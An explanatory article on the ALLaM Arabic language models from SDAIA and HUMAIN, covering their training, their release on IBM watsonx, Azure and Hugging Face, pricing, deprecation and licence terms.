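# How the ALLaM Arabic language model was distributed: IBM watsonx, Microsoft Azure and open weights

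## What ALLaM is and which versions were released

ALLaM, short for Arabic Large Language Model, is a family of AI models that process and produce text in Arabic and English. The National Center for AI, part of the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), built the family in Riyadh and opened a trial version to the public in May 2023. HUMAIN, the AI company of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), has run the project since 2025. The name covers at least six models that differ in size, training and how outsiders could access them, and press reports have sometimes confused them.

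### From SDAIA to HUMAIN

The 2023 trial was a chat app that SDAIA kept open for only a limited time. Meanwhile, SDAIA was collecting Arabic text. According to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia's Allam LLM now available on Microsoft Azure* (2024), 16 public bodies contributed to a collection of 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which included the text of 300 Arabic books. SDAIA also had 400 subject specialists ask the model a total of more than a million questions.

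Outside developers had to wait a year after the trial to use ALLaM. IBM (2024) announced on 21 May that ALLaM was running on watsonx, its AI platform for businesses. Microsoft followed in September with a different, smaller ALLaM model on its Azure cloud. According to the timeline in Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*, another small model appeared in early 2025 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models as files.

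On 12 May 2025 PIF (2025) announced HUMAIN, a company chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman with a remit ranging from data centres to Arabic language models. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite* describes the company as a merger of the Saudi Company for AI and SDAIA's model development team, with added specialists from Aramco Digital and Tonomus, two other Saudi technology companies. HUMAIN also took over the development and commercialisation of ALLaM. Middle East AI News dates the change in ownership of the brand and development project to the May 2025 launch, and adds that HUMAIN continues to work with SDAIA.

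The labels on the older models have been only partly updated. The downloadable model is now under HUMAIN's account on Hugging Face, but its description still credits the National Center for AI, and its sample code still points to an earlier account called ALLaM-AI. Microsoft's Azure catalogue still lists SDAIA as the provider. The organisation named on a model is therefore little help in working out when the model dates from.

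### Parameters, weights and tokens

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts the next piece of text well. The finished numbers are called weights. SDAIA trained ALLaM in a format that uses two bytes per number, so the weights of a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model take up about 14 gigabytes, which a good desktop graphics card can hold. A 70B model takes up about 140 gigabytes and needs data-centre hardware.

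Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, alter it, and keep using it whatever its makers later decide. With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights, and the user sends text over the internet, gets text back and usually pays by the token. A model's context window, the most text it can handle at once, is also measured in tokens. The 13B model on watsonx and both public 7B models have a window of 4,096 tokens for the prompt and answer together, which is small by the standards of 2026.

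Most of the training is pretraining, in which the model learns to continue ordinary text. A model that has only been pretrained is a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with more questions. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model further on example requests with suitable answers, and "instruct" in a model's name means it has been trained this way. SDAIA's model cards (the developer's own descriptions of each model) list 7 million such examples and 260,000 preference pairs, each containing a better and a worse answer to the same request. In *ALLaM*, the project's main technical paper, Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2025) write that they added the pairs because the models were terse and had few guardrails after instruction tuning alone. The team started with 25,854 examples whose preferred answers had been checked by people, then had the model generate ten more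 answers to each prompt to serve as the rejected ones. After filtering, about 245,000 pairs remained.

### Training on top of Llama 2

Pretraining accounts for most of the computing. The first version of *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) reports about 5 million hours of graphics-processor time for the whole programme, on a cluster of between 128 and 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips. A team can't freely repeat training runs at that scale, so SDAIA's researchers experimented on Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta had already pretrained, and used what they learned to train their own models from scratch.

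The model on watsonx, ALLaM-1-13b-instruct, comes from the Llama 2 work. Its model card, SDAIA's *ALLaM-1-13b-instruct*, gives 2 trillion tokens of training inherited from Meta and 1 trillion more of English and Arabic. (For the 13B model in the paper, Bari and colleagues give 1.2 trillion additional tokens. The gap could be rounding or a separate training run.)

Llama 2's tokenizer, which cuts text into entries from a fixed vocabulary before the model processes it, was poorly suited to Arabic. Meta chose the 32,000 entries mainly for English, and the tokenizer often split Arabic words into single letters or even the bytes that encode them. According to Bari and colleagues, this means that the training text takes up more tokens than it needs, the model has to produce more tokens for every word it writes, and less text fits in the context window.

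The remedy was to train a second tokenizer on Arabic alone and add the entries that Llama 2's vocabulary lacked, bringing the vocabulary to 61,568 entries. The number of tokens per Arabic word, called fertility, fell to the level of the Arabic-only tokenizer. As a hypothetical example, if the average fell from six tokens per word to two, a 4,096-token window would hold about 2,050 Arabic words instead of about 680, and an answer of a given length would take a third as many computing steps. For customers billed by the token, the cost per word would also fall to a third.

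A model represents each token in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding, and Llama 2 had no embeddings for the new tokens. The researchers compared two ways of setting their initial values. One used random numbers. The other split each new token into the pieces that the old tokenizer would have used and averaged their embeddings. If the old pieces are p₁ to pₖ, the new token starts at (e(p₁) + … + e(pₖ)) / k, where e stands for a piece's embedding. The model learned much faster when it started from the averages.

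### Why English stays in the mix

A long run of training on Arabic alone can wipe out an English model's old abilities, because a neural network adjusts the same weights for everything it learns. Including English text in the mix guards against this effect, known as catastrophic forgetting. Bari and colleagues tried six ratios of Arabic to English, in runs of up to 20 billion tokens, and scored each on knowledge questions in both languages. The best ratio was 45% Arabic to 55% English.

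A second reason is that Arabic text is scarce. The team had 4 trillion tokens of usable English but only 270 billion tokens of text originally written in Arabic, from websites, books, news and transcribed audio. They doubled the Arabic by machine-translating English encyclopedia articles, books, web pages and scientific papers. Half of ALLaM's Arabic pretraining text is therefore translated English, though the model is promoted for its cultural authenticity. In a comparison that ran to 500 billion tokens, training with the translations was more stable and the model lost less of its ability in English.

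The researchers kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, at the low value Meta had used at the end of its training, because raising it caused the forgetting they wanted to avoid. They also decided not to use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, because it helped Arabic slightly but hurt English.

"ALLaM: Large Language Models for Arabic and English" reports in its abstract that the method works "without any catastrophic forgetting", and SDAIA repeats nearly the same words in the Azure and Hugging Face model cards. The paper's training curves support a weaker claim. The smaller models, which were the ones released to the public, got somewhat worse at HellaSwag, an English test of everyday reasoning, once Arabic was added to the training data, while the 70B model had the capacity to improve in both languages together.

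### Training from scratch

For the second route, the team kept the data mixture but started from random weights instead of Meta's. The 7B models released on Azure and Hugging Face were trained this way, first on 4 trillion tokens of English and then on 1.2 trillion tokens of mixed Arabic and English. SDAIA could design the tokenizer for both languages from the outset, so it didn't have to extend an existing vocabulary.

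The ALLaM models trained from scratch began with four trillion tokens of English. Bari and colleagues chose this order after trials with 1-billion-parameter models, in which starting with both languages at once sometimes weakened the English or slowed the learning of both. They suspect that the larger language dilutes the scarcer one, but present this as a hypothesis based on small models. "From scratch" therefore does not mean trained mainly on Arabic, which by these figures makes up roughly a tenth of everything the 7B models processed in pretraining.

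The team also trained a 34B model from scratch with some changes to the method. Instruction examples made up 12% of the second stage, and the share of translated Arabic fell from 22.5% to 16%.

### The versions

| Model | Size | Origin | Context window | Route to the public | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-1-13b-instruct | 13B | Llama 2, trained further | 4,096 tokens | Hosted on IBM watsonx | May 2024 |
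| ALLaM-2-7b-instruct | 7B | From scratch | 4,096 tokens | Hosted on Microsoft Azure | September 2024 |
| ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview | 7B | From scratch | 4,096 tokens | Download from Hugging Face | Early 2025 |
| ALLaM 34B | 34B | From scratch | – | HUMAIN Chat | August 2025 |
| ALLaM 70B | 70B | Llama 2, trained further | – | None; research paper only | Paper of July 2024 |
| ALLaM 7B (Llama 2 version) | 7B | Llama 2, trained further | – | None; research paper only | Paper of July 2024 |

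SDAIA and HUMAIN offered only ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview for public download, not the 13B, 34B or 70B models. The 70B model did best on most of the Arabic tests in SDAIA's own paper. Its additional training used 600 billion tokens, compared with 1.2 trillion for the smaller models.

The two public 7B models share a training recipe, a context window and the same counts of instructions and preference pairs. However, SDAIA reports slightly different test scores for them, and the downloadable model has two revisions, v1 and v2, so a result for one model may not hold for the other. The specifications table in SDAIA's Azure card, *ALLaM-2-7b-instruct*, lists 4 trillion plus 1.2 trillion training tokens, but a later paragraph gives the total as 4 trillion. HUMAIN's Hugging Face card, *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview*, gives the correct total of 5.2 trillion.

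### Is the Azure model a version of Llama?

On the Azure card, SDAIA states that ALLaM-2-7b-instruct "is trained from scratch". The card explains that ALLaM-1 refers to continued training of an existing open model, while ALLaM-2 refers to training from scratch. Some press reports wrongly describe the 7B model as a Llama 2 derivative. For example, Middle East AI News's report on the Azure launch described the 7B, 13B and 70B models together as "based on Meta's Llama 2".

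SDAIA trained the model it gave to Microsoft from scratch, but that model is easy to mistake for one built on Llama 2. SDAIA did build a separate 7B model on Llama 2, shown in the last row of the table, and Bari and colleagues copied Llama 2's architecture, the arrangement of the network's layers, for their from-scratch models. A developer who inspects the Azure or Hugging Face model may well find a design like Llama's, but SDAIA trained the weights itself. The naming has also changed, and on Hugging Face plain "ALLaM" now means trained from scratch, while "ALLaM-Adapted" is one of the labels for models that continue from someone else's weights. The distinction has legal consequences because Meta's Llama 2 licence applies to models built from Meta's weights.

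### ALLaM 34B and HUMAIN Chat

HUMAIN's first ALLaM release was HUMAIN Chat, a consumer app for the web, iPhone and Android that runs on ALLaM 34B and launched on 25 August 2025, first in Saudi Arabia (HUMAIN, 2025). The app can search the web, accept spoken Arabic in several dialects and switch between Arabic and English within a conversation. HUMAIN hosts all of it inside the kingdom to comply with Saudi data protection law. The company says more than 120 AI specialists worked on the project, and over 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators helped refine the answers. The app is free, according to Arab News' *Tech company Humain to launch Allam, first Saudi-developed Arabic AI model*. Despite that headline, this was not ALLaM's first release, as SDAIA had been releasing versions for over a year.

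Sources differ on who built ALLaM 34B. At launch, Middle East AI News called it the first ALLaM model by HUMAIN. But Bari and colleagues, all at SDAIA, had already described a 34B model trained from scratch in their paper for ICLR, a machine learning conference held in April 2025, before HUMAIN existed. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, an outside study, describes the model as SDAIA's, later adopted by HUMAIN. HUMAIN writes that the model "builds on" earlier ones from the National Center for AI. Most likely, the team took its 34B model to HUMAIN when it moved there and kept working on it. If so, the training details in the ICLR paper are a fair guide to the model behind the app, but perhaps not an exact description.

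In September 2026 HUMAIN unveiled humain-m3, an Arabic model with 428 billion parameters that does not belong in the table. HUMAIN commissioned it from the Chinese developer MiniMax, which based it on its own MiniMax-M3, as Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World's First Arabic LLM Built on China's MiniMax-M3* (2026) reports. HUMAIN offered it as a research preview and planned to publish the weights after safety training. Middle East AI News (2026) describes it as a complement to the ALLaM family, which HUMAIN is still developing.

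## Access through IBM watsonx and Microsoft Azure

Outside developers first gained access to ALLaM through two American companies. IBM offers ALLaM-1-13b-instruct on watsonx, and Microsoft offers ALLaM-2-7b-instruct on Azure. In August 2026, HUMAIN announced a new plan to offer ALLaM through Microsoft, and eight days later it introduced humain-m3.

### The launch on watsonx

SDAIA and IBM presented ALLaM on 21 May 2024 at Think, IBM's annual conference, in Boston. In a joint statement, they described the model as "fully operational" and invited businesses and government bodies to train, tune and deploy it on watsonx. They also called it open-source, with an optional acceptable use policy, although SDAIA never released the 13B model for public download.

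IBM sells its own Granite models on watsonx alongside those of other developers. IBM (2024) announced ALLaM together with a deal to offer models from the French company Mistral, and noted that Meta's Llama 3 had become available on the platform on 18 April. IBM's customers could therefore already use a newer generation of Llama than the one ALLaM was built from when ALLaM arrived.

### Paying by the token

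IBM runs a copy of ALLaM that its customers share, and charges them by the token. In April 2026, the price was $0.001908 per 1,000 tokens for both input and output, according to IBM's *Supported foundation models in watsonx.ai*. Ten million tokens therefore cost $19.08, compared with $7.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, a newer Meta model with more than five times as many parameters.

Some models cost more for output than for input, so the table is based on a customer who sends 5 million tokens and receives 5 million.

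| Model on watsonx, April 2026 | Input, per 1,000 tokens | Output, per 1,000 tokens | Cost of 10 million tokens | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-1-13b-instruct | $0.001908 | $0.001908 | $19.08 | 4,096 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $0.000636 | $0.001908 | $12.72 | 256,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $0.0007526 | $0.0007526 | $7.53 | 131,072 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | $0.000159 | $0.000636 | $3.98 | 131,072 |
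| Granite 4 Small (IBM) | $0.0000636 | $0.000265 | $1.64 | 131,072 |

IBM charged the same price for ALLaM and one other model, mt0-xxl-13b, an older multilingual system with the same parameter count and context window. The price is therefore probably an old rate for models of that size, not a premium for Arabic.

Tokenizers split text differently, so a model with a higher price per token can still be cheaper per word. ALLaM cost about 2.5 times as much per token as Llama 3.3, so it would have been cheaper per word only if Llama 3.3 split the same Arabic text into more than 2.5 times as many tokens. Llama 2's tokenizer might have produced that many, but Llama 3.3's is unlikely to, because Meta gave Llama 3 a vocabulary four times as large.

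For many developers, ALLaM's context window is a bigger obstacle than its price, because Llama 3.3's is 32 times as large. A developer could send Llama 3.3 a 100,000-token report in one request, but for ALLaM would have to split it into at least 25 pieces and combine the answers, or build a search tool that picks out a few relevant passages for each question. ALLaM is better suited to short exchanges, such as answering a customer's question or summarising a letter.

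### Dedicated copies and customers' own machines

A customer who doesn't want to share hardware can pay IBM by the hour to run a separate copy of the model. IBM charges for the graphics processor (GPU) and, for certain models, adds an access fee. It listed access fees of $8.60 to $34.30 an hour for several Mistral models but none for ALLaM.

Whether a dedicated copy saves money depends on traffic. One dollar buys about 524,000 tokens from the shared copy. If a dedicated copy costs r dollars an hour, it is cheaper only if the customer processes more than 524,000 × r tokens an hour. At a hypothetical $5 an hour, the threshold is 2.6 million tokens, or about 640 requests that each fill the entire context window. A busy call centre might reach that level, but the shared copy would be cheaper for an office that uses the model occasionally.

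IBM also sells watsonx.ai as software that customers can run on their own clusters, so prompts and answers can stay on the customer's premises. For ALLaM, IBM specifies 96 gigabytes of RAM, 30 gigabytes of storage and a single GPU. Its rule of thumb for GPU memory is 3 gigabytes per billion parameters, plus 1 gigabyte per 100,000 tokens of context. That comes to about 39 gigabytes for the 13B model, which fits on the 48-gigabyte Nvidia L40S, the smallest card IBM supports for ALLaM. Customers can also divide some of the larger cards among several models.

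These private installations allow full fine-tuning, in which customers adjust all of the model's weights using their own examples, but this requires a larger card such as an A100 or H100. IBM's cloud was more restrictive by July 2026, when IBM's *Regional availability of services and features* listed only two models that customers could tune in its Tuning Studio, a Granite model and Llama 3.1 8B. The launch statement had promised tuning of ALLaM without mentioning this limit.

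### Data centres and the DEEM government cloud

In July 2026 IBM offered the shared copy of ALLaM in one of nine data centres and dedicated copies in five of them. The nine were in the United States, Canada, Germany, Britain, India, Japan and Australia. None was in the Middle East, so a Saudi company that used ALLaM on IBM's cloud had to send its text abroad.

Saudi government bodies can instead use ALLaM through DEEM, a cloud that SDAIA runs for them. Ayman AlRashed, IBM's regional vice president for Saudi Arabia, wrote in February 2025 that watsonx.ai and ALLaM were available there as a managed service, so agencies do not have to install or maintain the software themselves. DEEM hosted 190 government entities and had consolidated 258 data centres, according to AlRashed (2025) in *Powered by IBM watsonx*, but he does not say how many of those entities use ALLaM. He also writes that organisations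 process Arabic data faster and more accurately with ALLaM, but he names no agency and gives no measurements.

### What deprecation means for ALLaM users

Providers may retire the models they host. IBM first deprecates a model, keeping it running but intending to remove it. Customers then see a warning icon in the product and receive a notice with each answer. IBM's *Foundation model lifecycle* states that IBM gives at least 30 days' notice before removing another developer's model from its shared hardware. For its own models, IBM keeps the old version available for at least 90 days after releasing an update. During the notice period, IBM may block new deployments and tuning, but existing applications can keep using the model.

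After the withdrawal date, customers have to switch their saved prompts and notebooks to a different model. Changing the model name in the code is easy, but instructions that worked well with ALLaM may work badly with its replacement, so developers have to test the application again in Arabic. Thirty days is a short time for a government department or a bank to do this.

In 2026, the status of ALLaM-1-13b-instruct depended on the edition of watsonx. In June, IBM marked the model as deprecated in the documentation for the edition that customers run on their own clusters. The April list of deprecated models for the cloud edition did not include it, and in July IBM still offered both shared and dedicated copies on the cloud. Any later withdrawal from the cloud should appear under "What's new" in IBM's documentation.

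There are signs that IBM may withdraw the cloud version too. IBM scheduled the chat version of Llama 2 13B for withdrawal on 30 January 2026, and by July it was no longer on the company's regional lists. The shared copy of mt0-xxl-13b was removed between April and July, leaving ALLaM as the only language model on the shared service with a context window as small as 4,096 tokens. IBM keeps some withdrawn models available as dedicated copies. It also lets customers upload their own models, but to upload the cloud version of ALLaM they would need its weights, which SDAIA has not published.

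### ALLaM-2-7b-instruct on Azure

SDAIA and Microsoft announced the Azure version of ALLaM in September 2024 at the Global AI Summit in Riyadh. They described it as generally available, a term for products that have left limited testing and are open to ordinary customers. SDAIA had also built and trained the model on Azure, according to the companies' release, published by Zawya (2024). At the same time, they announced a centre for generative AI and a training academy.

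*Introducing SDAIA and Their Latest Arabic LLM on Azure AI Model Catalog*, a Microsoft employee's blog post of 10 September (CCrestana, 2024), explains how to deploy ALLaM-2-7B. The developer searches for the model in the catalogue in Azure AI Studio, now part of Microsoft Foundry, and deploys it in a chosen region. Azure then provides an endpoint, a web address where the developer's software can send text and receive the model's answer. According to the post, developers can also fine-tune the model with their own data.

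SDAIA's catalogue entry includes a sample request, in English and Arabic, for instructions on making a cup of tea. The request sets the temperature to 0.6, which makes the model favour likely tokens more strongly. If one token is twice as probable as another, dividing the model's raw scores by 0.6 raises the odds from 2:1 to about 3.2:1. The request also sets top-p to 0.9, which limits the choice to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities together reach 90%, and caps the answer at 200 tokens. The English sample answer stops mid-sentence, probably because it reached the cap.

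The model doesn't need a system prompt (standing instructions on how to behave), but developers can add one in Arabic or English. SDAIA warns that the model may give biased, wrong or outdated answers, and tells developers to run their own safety tests and filter harmful content.

The customer pays Microsoft for the deployment, but neither SDAIA's entry nor CCrestana gives a price. The sample request follows the format that Azure uses for models on rented virtual machines, so the customer probably pays by the hour, regardless of how many tokens the model processes. In that case, a small project would pay for idle time on Azure, which it could avoid by using IBM's shared copy.

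The entry was still in the catalogue in late November 2026. In April 2026, more than a year and a half after the launch, it was the only model on Microsoft's publisher page *SDAIA*, and SDAIA had not added a larger version or a successor there.

### The 2026 agreement with Microsoft

On 26 August 2026, HUMAIN (2026) announced a long-term collaboration with Microsoft that starts with ALLaM. The companies intend to offer ALLaM models in Microsoft Foundry, where developers could use them to build applications. They also plan to connect ALLaM to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, so that organisations could create Arabic-language agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence). HUMAIN's specialists will join Microsoft engineers who work on site to help customers choose and deploy uses for AI.

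Azure had offered an ALLaM model for almost two years by then, so the Foundry listing is new only if it brings a different model. HUMAIN did not name a version. The most likely candidate is ALLaM 34B, the model behind HUMAIN Chat, which has nearly five times as many parameters as the 2024 model. In August 2025, HUMAIN's web page *POWERING THE NEXT GENERATION OF AI* already listed developer access to it as "coming soon". Some organisations have arranged access to ALLaM directly instead. For example, Zawya reports that HUMAIN customised HUMAIN Chat for the Saudi Interior Ministry's Absher platform.

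The Copilot connection would be new regardless of which model HUMAIN supplies. Employees could use ALLaM in office software their organisation already has, whereas the 2024 model requires a developer to set up an endpoint and build an application around it.

HUMAIN described all of this as a plan and gave no launch date or price. The announcement does not show that customers can use the new service. In late November 2026, the entry for ALLaM-2-7b-instruct did not mention HUMAIN or Copilot.

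### humain-m3 and the future of ALLaM

HUMAIN unveiled humain-m3, the model it commissioned from MiniMax, on 3 September 2026 at LEAP, a technology fair in Riyadh. The research preview runs on HUMAIN Node, the company's platform for developers and businesses. MiniMax continued the pretraining of MiniMax-M3 with more than a trillion tokens of text originally in Arabic, according to the announcement published by GDN Online.

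SDAIA used the same basic approach for its first ALLaM models, starting from Llama 2. The main change for humain-m3 is the amount of original Arabic text, which HUMAIN reports as roughly four times what SDAIA's team had, though this figure may count some text more than once. The base model, MiniMax-M3, is also far stronger than Llama 2. It already handled images, very long inputs and software tools, and humain-m3 appeared only three months after it, according to Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户* (2026).

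Humain-m3 uses only about 23 billion of its 428 billion parameters for each token. It has a mixture-of-experts design, which divides parts of the network into many smaller networks and sends each token through only a few of them. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the whole model must be loaded. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would need about 856 gigabytes, compared with 26 for ALLaM-1-13b-instruct. Few of the developers who could run a small ALLaM model on one graphics card could run humain-m3 themselves.

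In HUMAIN's own tests, humain-m3 averaged 89.37% on seven public Arabic benchmarks and came first on five of them. Its base model, MiniMax-M3, scored 80.34%, so the additional training on Arabic text raised the average by about nine percentage points. Wallstreetcn gives averages of 87.34% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 87.30% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, only about two points below humain-m3. Both companies have since released stronger models.

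HUMAIN aimed to publish the weights in October 2026, under MiniMax's community licence, but there was no sign of them by early December. Until HUMAIN releases them, developers depend on its servers, much as watsonx customers depend on IBM's.

The Microsoft and MiniMax announcements came just over a week apart. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes them as part of a Saudi policy of deepening AI ties with China while seeking major American partnerships. Wallstreetcn gives a practical reason for governments to prefer building on open models, which is that a country that depends on a hosted foreign model can lose access to it. In June 2026, a US export-control order interrupted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

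HUMAIN is still developing ALLaM but has not said how it will divide the work between ALLaM and humain-m3, or whether a future ALLaM will also start from another developer's model. In November 2026, HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, presented plans for a 3-trillion-parameter open-weight model, described as the world's largest, to be available in Saudi Arabia in December (Alhamawi, 2026, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*). It would have nearly 90 times as many parameters as ALLaM 34B.

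## The Hugging Face release, the licences and what developers did

SDAIA put ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview on Hugging Face on 13 February 2025, according to LM Market Cap's *HUMAIN's ALLaM* (2026). It is the only ALLaM model that anyone can download. A developer had uploaded compressed copies of a modified version by about 22 February, which is consistent with that release date.

SDAIA wanted to give researchers and developers easier access to the model, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA Lists ALLaM 7B Arabic Language Model on Hugging Face*. At the LEAP fair that month, the American chip company Qualcomm had announced that ALLaM was also available on its AI cloud.

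### What SDAIA released and what it kept

The download contains the weights of one instruction-tuned model, its tokenizer and a configuration file. SDAIA did not release the base model, which has had only pretraining, although Bari and colleagues report test scores for it. Developers who want to do their own instruction tuning often prefer a base model, but with ALLaM they have to start from a model whose way of answering SDAIA has already shaped.

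HUMAIN's model card gives the number of training tokens and names the Nvidia software that SDAIA built its training code on, but it doesn't provide the data or the code. Outsiders can change the model, but without these they can't repeat its training or check which texts it learned from.

HUMAIN lists two revisions, v1 (the "old release") and v2, but gives no upload date for v2. The second revision was probably online by mid-July 2025. The Fanar team, which develops Arabic models in Qatar, tested it in *Fanar 2.0*, published in March 2026. In May 2026, a list that the developer Dawood Saleh keeps on Hugging Face still gave 14 July 2025 as the model's last update.

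The card's test scores probably describe v1, because they match those on an earlier copy of the card, from HUMAIN's predecessor account, that listed no revisions. Developers who load the model without specifying a revision get the repository's current default, so two studies of "ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview" may have used different weights.

In April 2026 LM Market Cap described the files under the old ALLaM-AI account and HUMAIN's humain-ai account as identical, so developers did not have to replace the model when the account changed.

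### Running and changing the model

Developers who have the weights can read the numbers the model computes along the way and use them in training. Kantharuban and colleagues, in *Allam 7B idiolex*, did this to teach ALLaM to imitate individual writing styles. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

L = L_CE + α × (1 − cosine similarity)

L_CE measures how badly the model predicts the next token of the example answer. The second term is a penalty that compares the model's internal representation of its answer with a separate model's representation of the example's style. It is zero when the two representations point in the same direction, and α sets its weight. A developer who can only exchange text with a hosted ALLaM could not train it this way.

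Developers can also compress the weights to save memory. Cutting each weight from 16 bits to 4 would shrink the total from 14 GB to 3.5 GB, but each weight could then take only 16 values, so the model would lose some accuracy. Actual 4-bit files are somewhat larger because they also store scaling factors and keep some weights at higher precision. The two standard 4-bit files from mradermacher, in *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview-reasoning-GGUF*, are 4.04 and 4.26 GB.

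The model also needs memory for the conversation. For every token, it stores two lists of 4,096 numbers in each of its 32 layers. At two bytes per number, that is 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 524,288 bytes, or about half a megabyte. A full context window of 4,096 tokens adds about 2.1 GB.

| Bits per parameter | File size | Memory with a full context window |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 GB | 16.1 GB |
| 8 | 7.44 GB | 9.6 GB |
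| 4 | 4.26 GB | 6.4 GB |
| 2 | 2.68 GB | 4.8 GB |

The software that runs the model also needs a little memory, so a 16-bit copy with a full context window is slightly too large for a 16 GB graphics card. A 4-bit copy should fit on an 8 GB card in a gaming laptop.

### The ALLaM 1 licence

The 13B model on watsonx has its own licence, SDAIA's *اتفاقية ترخيص (علّام 1)* (2024), or "ALLaM 1 License Agreement". It dates the beta release to 23 April 2024, four weeks before the public launch. Its opening lines grant IBM's Saudi branch the right to use ALLaM on watsonx. The remaining terms apply to anyone who uses or distributes the model, and using any part of it counts as acceptance.

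Clause 1 lets users run, copy, distribute and modify the model anywhere in the world without paying SDAIA a royalty, though IBM still charges for computing. The right to distribute is of little use to customers on IBM's cloud, who never receive the weights. Middle East AI News pointed out in 2024 that only watsonx users had access to the model, despite the royalty-free licence.

The same clause sets three conditions. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must include both SDAIA's licence and Meta's Llama 2 licence. Users must obey the law and follow Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 2, which bans military uses, among other things. They may not use the model or its outputs to improve any large language model except ALLaM 1 and its derivatives.

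The last condition matters most to AI developers. A bank could send customers replies drafted by ALLaM-1-13b-instruct, but it could not use those replies to train a chatbot built on another company's model. Meta's licence has a similar ban, with an exception for Llama 2 and its derivatives. SDAIA's exception is narrower, so developers may not use ALLaM's outputs to improve even Llama 2. The first licence for the Falcon models, from the Abu Dhabi institute TII, instead treats a model trained on Falcon's outputs as a derivative of Falcon.

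Under clause 2, SDAIA adds no commercial conditions to those in the Llama 2 licence. That licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, a restriction that *SAFT* (2025) lists among the limits on Llama models. Saudi Arabia has about 35 million people, so the threshold affects only the largest global companies.

Clauses 3 to 5 are more routine. SDAIA provides the model without a warranty and accepts no liability for indirect losses. Developers own the changes they make, but the licence lets them use SDAIA's trademarks only as needed to describe and redistribute the model.

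SDAIA can end the licence under clause 6 if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then stop using the model. Under clause 7, Saudi law applies and the Arabic text prevails over the English. Saudi law replaces the California law specified in Meta's licence, although a dispute with Meta itself might still fall under California law. Foreign companies have good reason to have a lawyer read the Arabic version. For example, its phrase for "royalty-free" literally means "free of ownership rights", though Arabic speakers commonly use it for royalties.

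### Was the watsonx model open source?

At the launch, IBM and SDAIA called ALLaM "open-source (with optional AUP)" (acceptable use policy). The licence requires users to follow Meta's policy. The companies may have meant a separate SDAIA policy, but their wording could lead a customer to think that no usage rules applied.

"Open-source" is also wrong, at least by the definition of the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the best-known standard. Under that definition, a licence can't discriminate against particular users or forbid particular uses. The ALLaM 1 licence does both, because it includes Meta's limit on very large companies and bans certain uses. The Initiative's later, October 2024 definition for AI systems also requires the training code and detailed information about the training data.

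Researchers often call models under such licences "open-weight" instead. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), for instance, classes the Llama 2 licence as open-weight and Apache 2.0, a widely used software licence, as open source. But even "open-weight" does not fit ALLaM-1-13b-instruct, because SDAIA never offered its weights for public download.

### The licence of the downloadable model

The ALLaM 1 licence covers only models built on Llama 2. SDAIA trained the Hugging Face model from scratch, so it could choose its own terms rather than pass on Meta's. The model card refers readers to a LICENSE file without naming the licence.

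Other descriptions of the licence conflict. mradermacher tagged the compressed reasoning version of ALLaM as Apache 2.0. The tag may have come from the modified model's own description, but that model's developer had no power to change SDAIA's terms. LM Market Cap's page for *HUMAIN ALLaM 7B Instruct (preview)* lists the licence as "Open Source" in one place and as a research licence in another.

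*Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes an "SDAIA License" that allows businesses and governments to use and adapt ALLaM. However, it describes a model based on Llama 2's architecture and trained on more than 3 trillion tokens, which suggests that the licence is for the 13B model.

None of this establishes whether companies may use the downloadable model commercially. Apache 2.0 would allow a company to sell a product built on ALLaM and train other models on its answers, while a research licence might forbid both. Companies would be wise to read the LICENSE file before building on the model and to keep a copy with the weights.

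On the Azure card, SDAIA again refers to a LICENSE file without giving its terms. The Hugging Face terms do not automatically apply to the Azure model.

| Licence or model | Commercial use | Redistribution | Using outputs to train other models | Governing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 1 licence (13B on watsonx) | Allowed within Llama 2's limits | Allowed with both licences attached | Only ALLaM 1 and its derivatives | Saudi Arabia |
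| Llama 2 licence | Allowed, but very large companies need Meta's permission | Allowed with the licence and a notice | Only Llama 2 and its derivatives | California |
| Apache 2.0 | Allowed | Allowed with notices and a record of changes | No restriction | None specified |
| ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview (Hugging Face) | Not stated on card | Not stated on card | Not stated on card | Not stated on card |
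| ALLaM-2-7b-instruct (Azure) | Not stated on card | Not stated on card | Not stated on card | Not stated on card |

Apache 2.0 also includes patent rights, according to the licence comparison in *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, And other SoTA* (2025). Two other Arabic model families use it. *A Parallel Multi-Dialect Arabic Dependency Treebank* (2026) lists Apache 2.0 as the licence for Qatar's Fanar 2 27B, and *When Similar Means Different* (2026) lists it for Jais 2 8B from the United Arab Emirates. A company that wants familiar licence terms can choose one of these instead of ALLaM.

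### How many people downloaded it

In August 2026, Hugging Face showed 11,081 downloads of ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview over the previous month. The figure on HUMAIN's earlier copy of the card was 9,932, and Saleh's list showed about 16,300 at the start of May 2026, along with 179 likes. There was still interest in the model a year and a half after its release, but three readings are too few to establish a trend.

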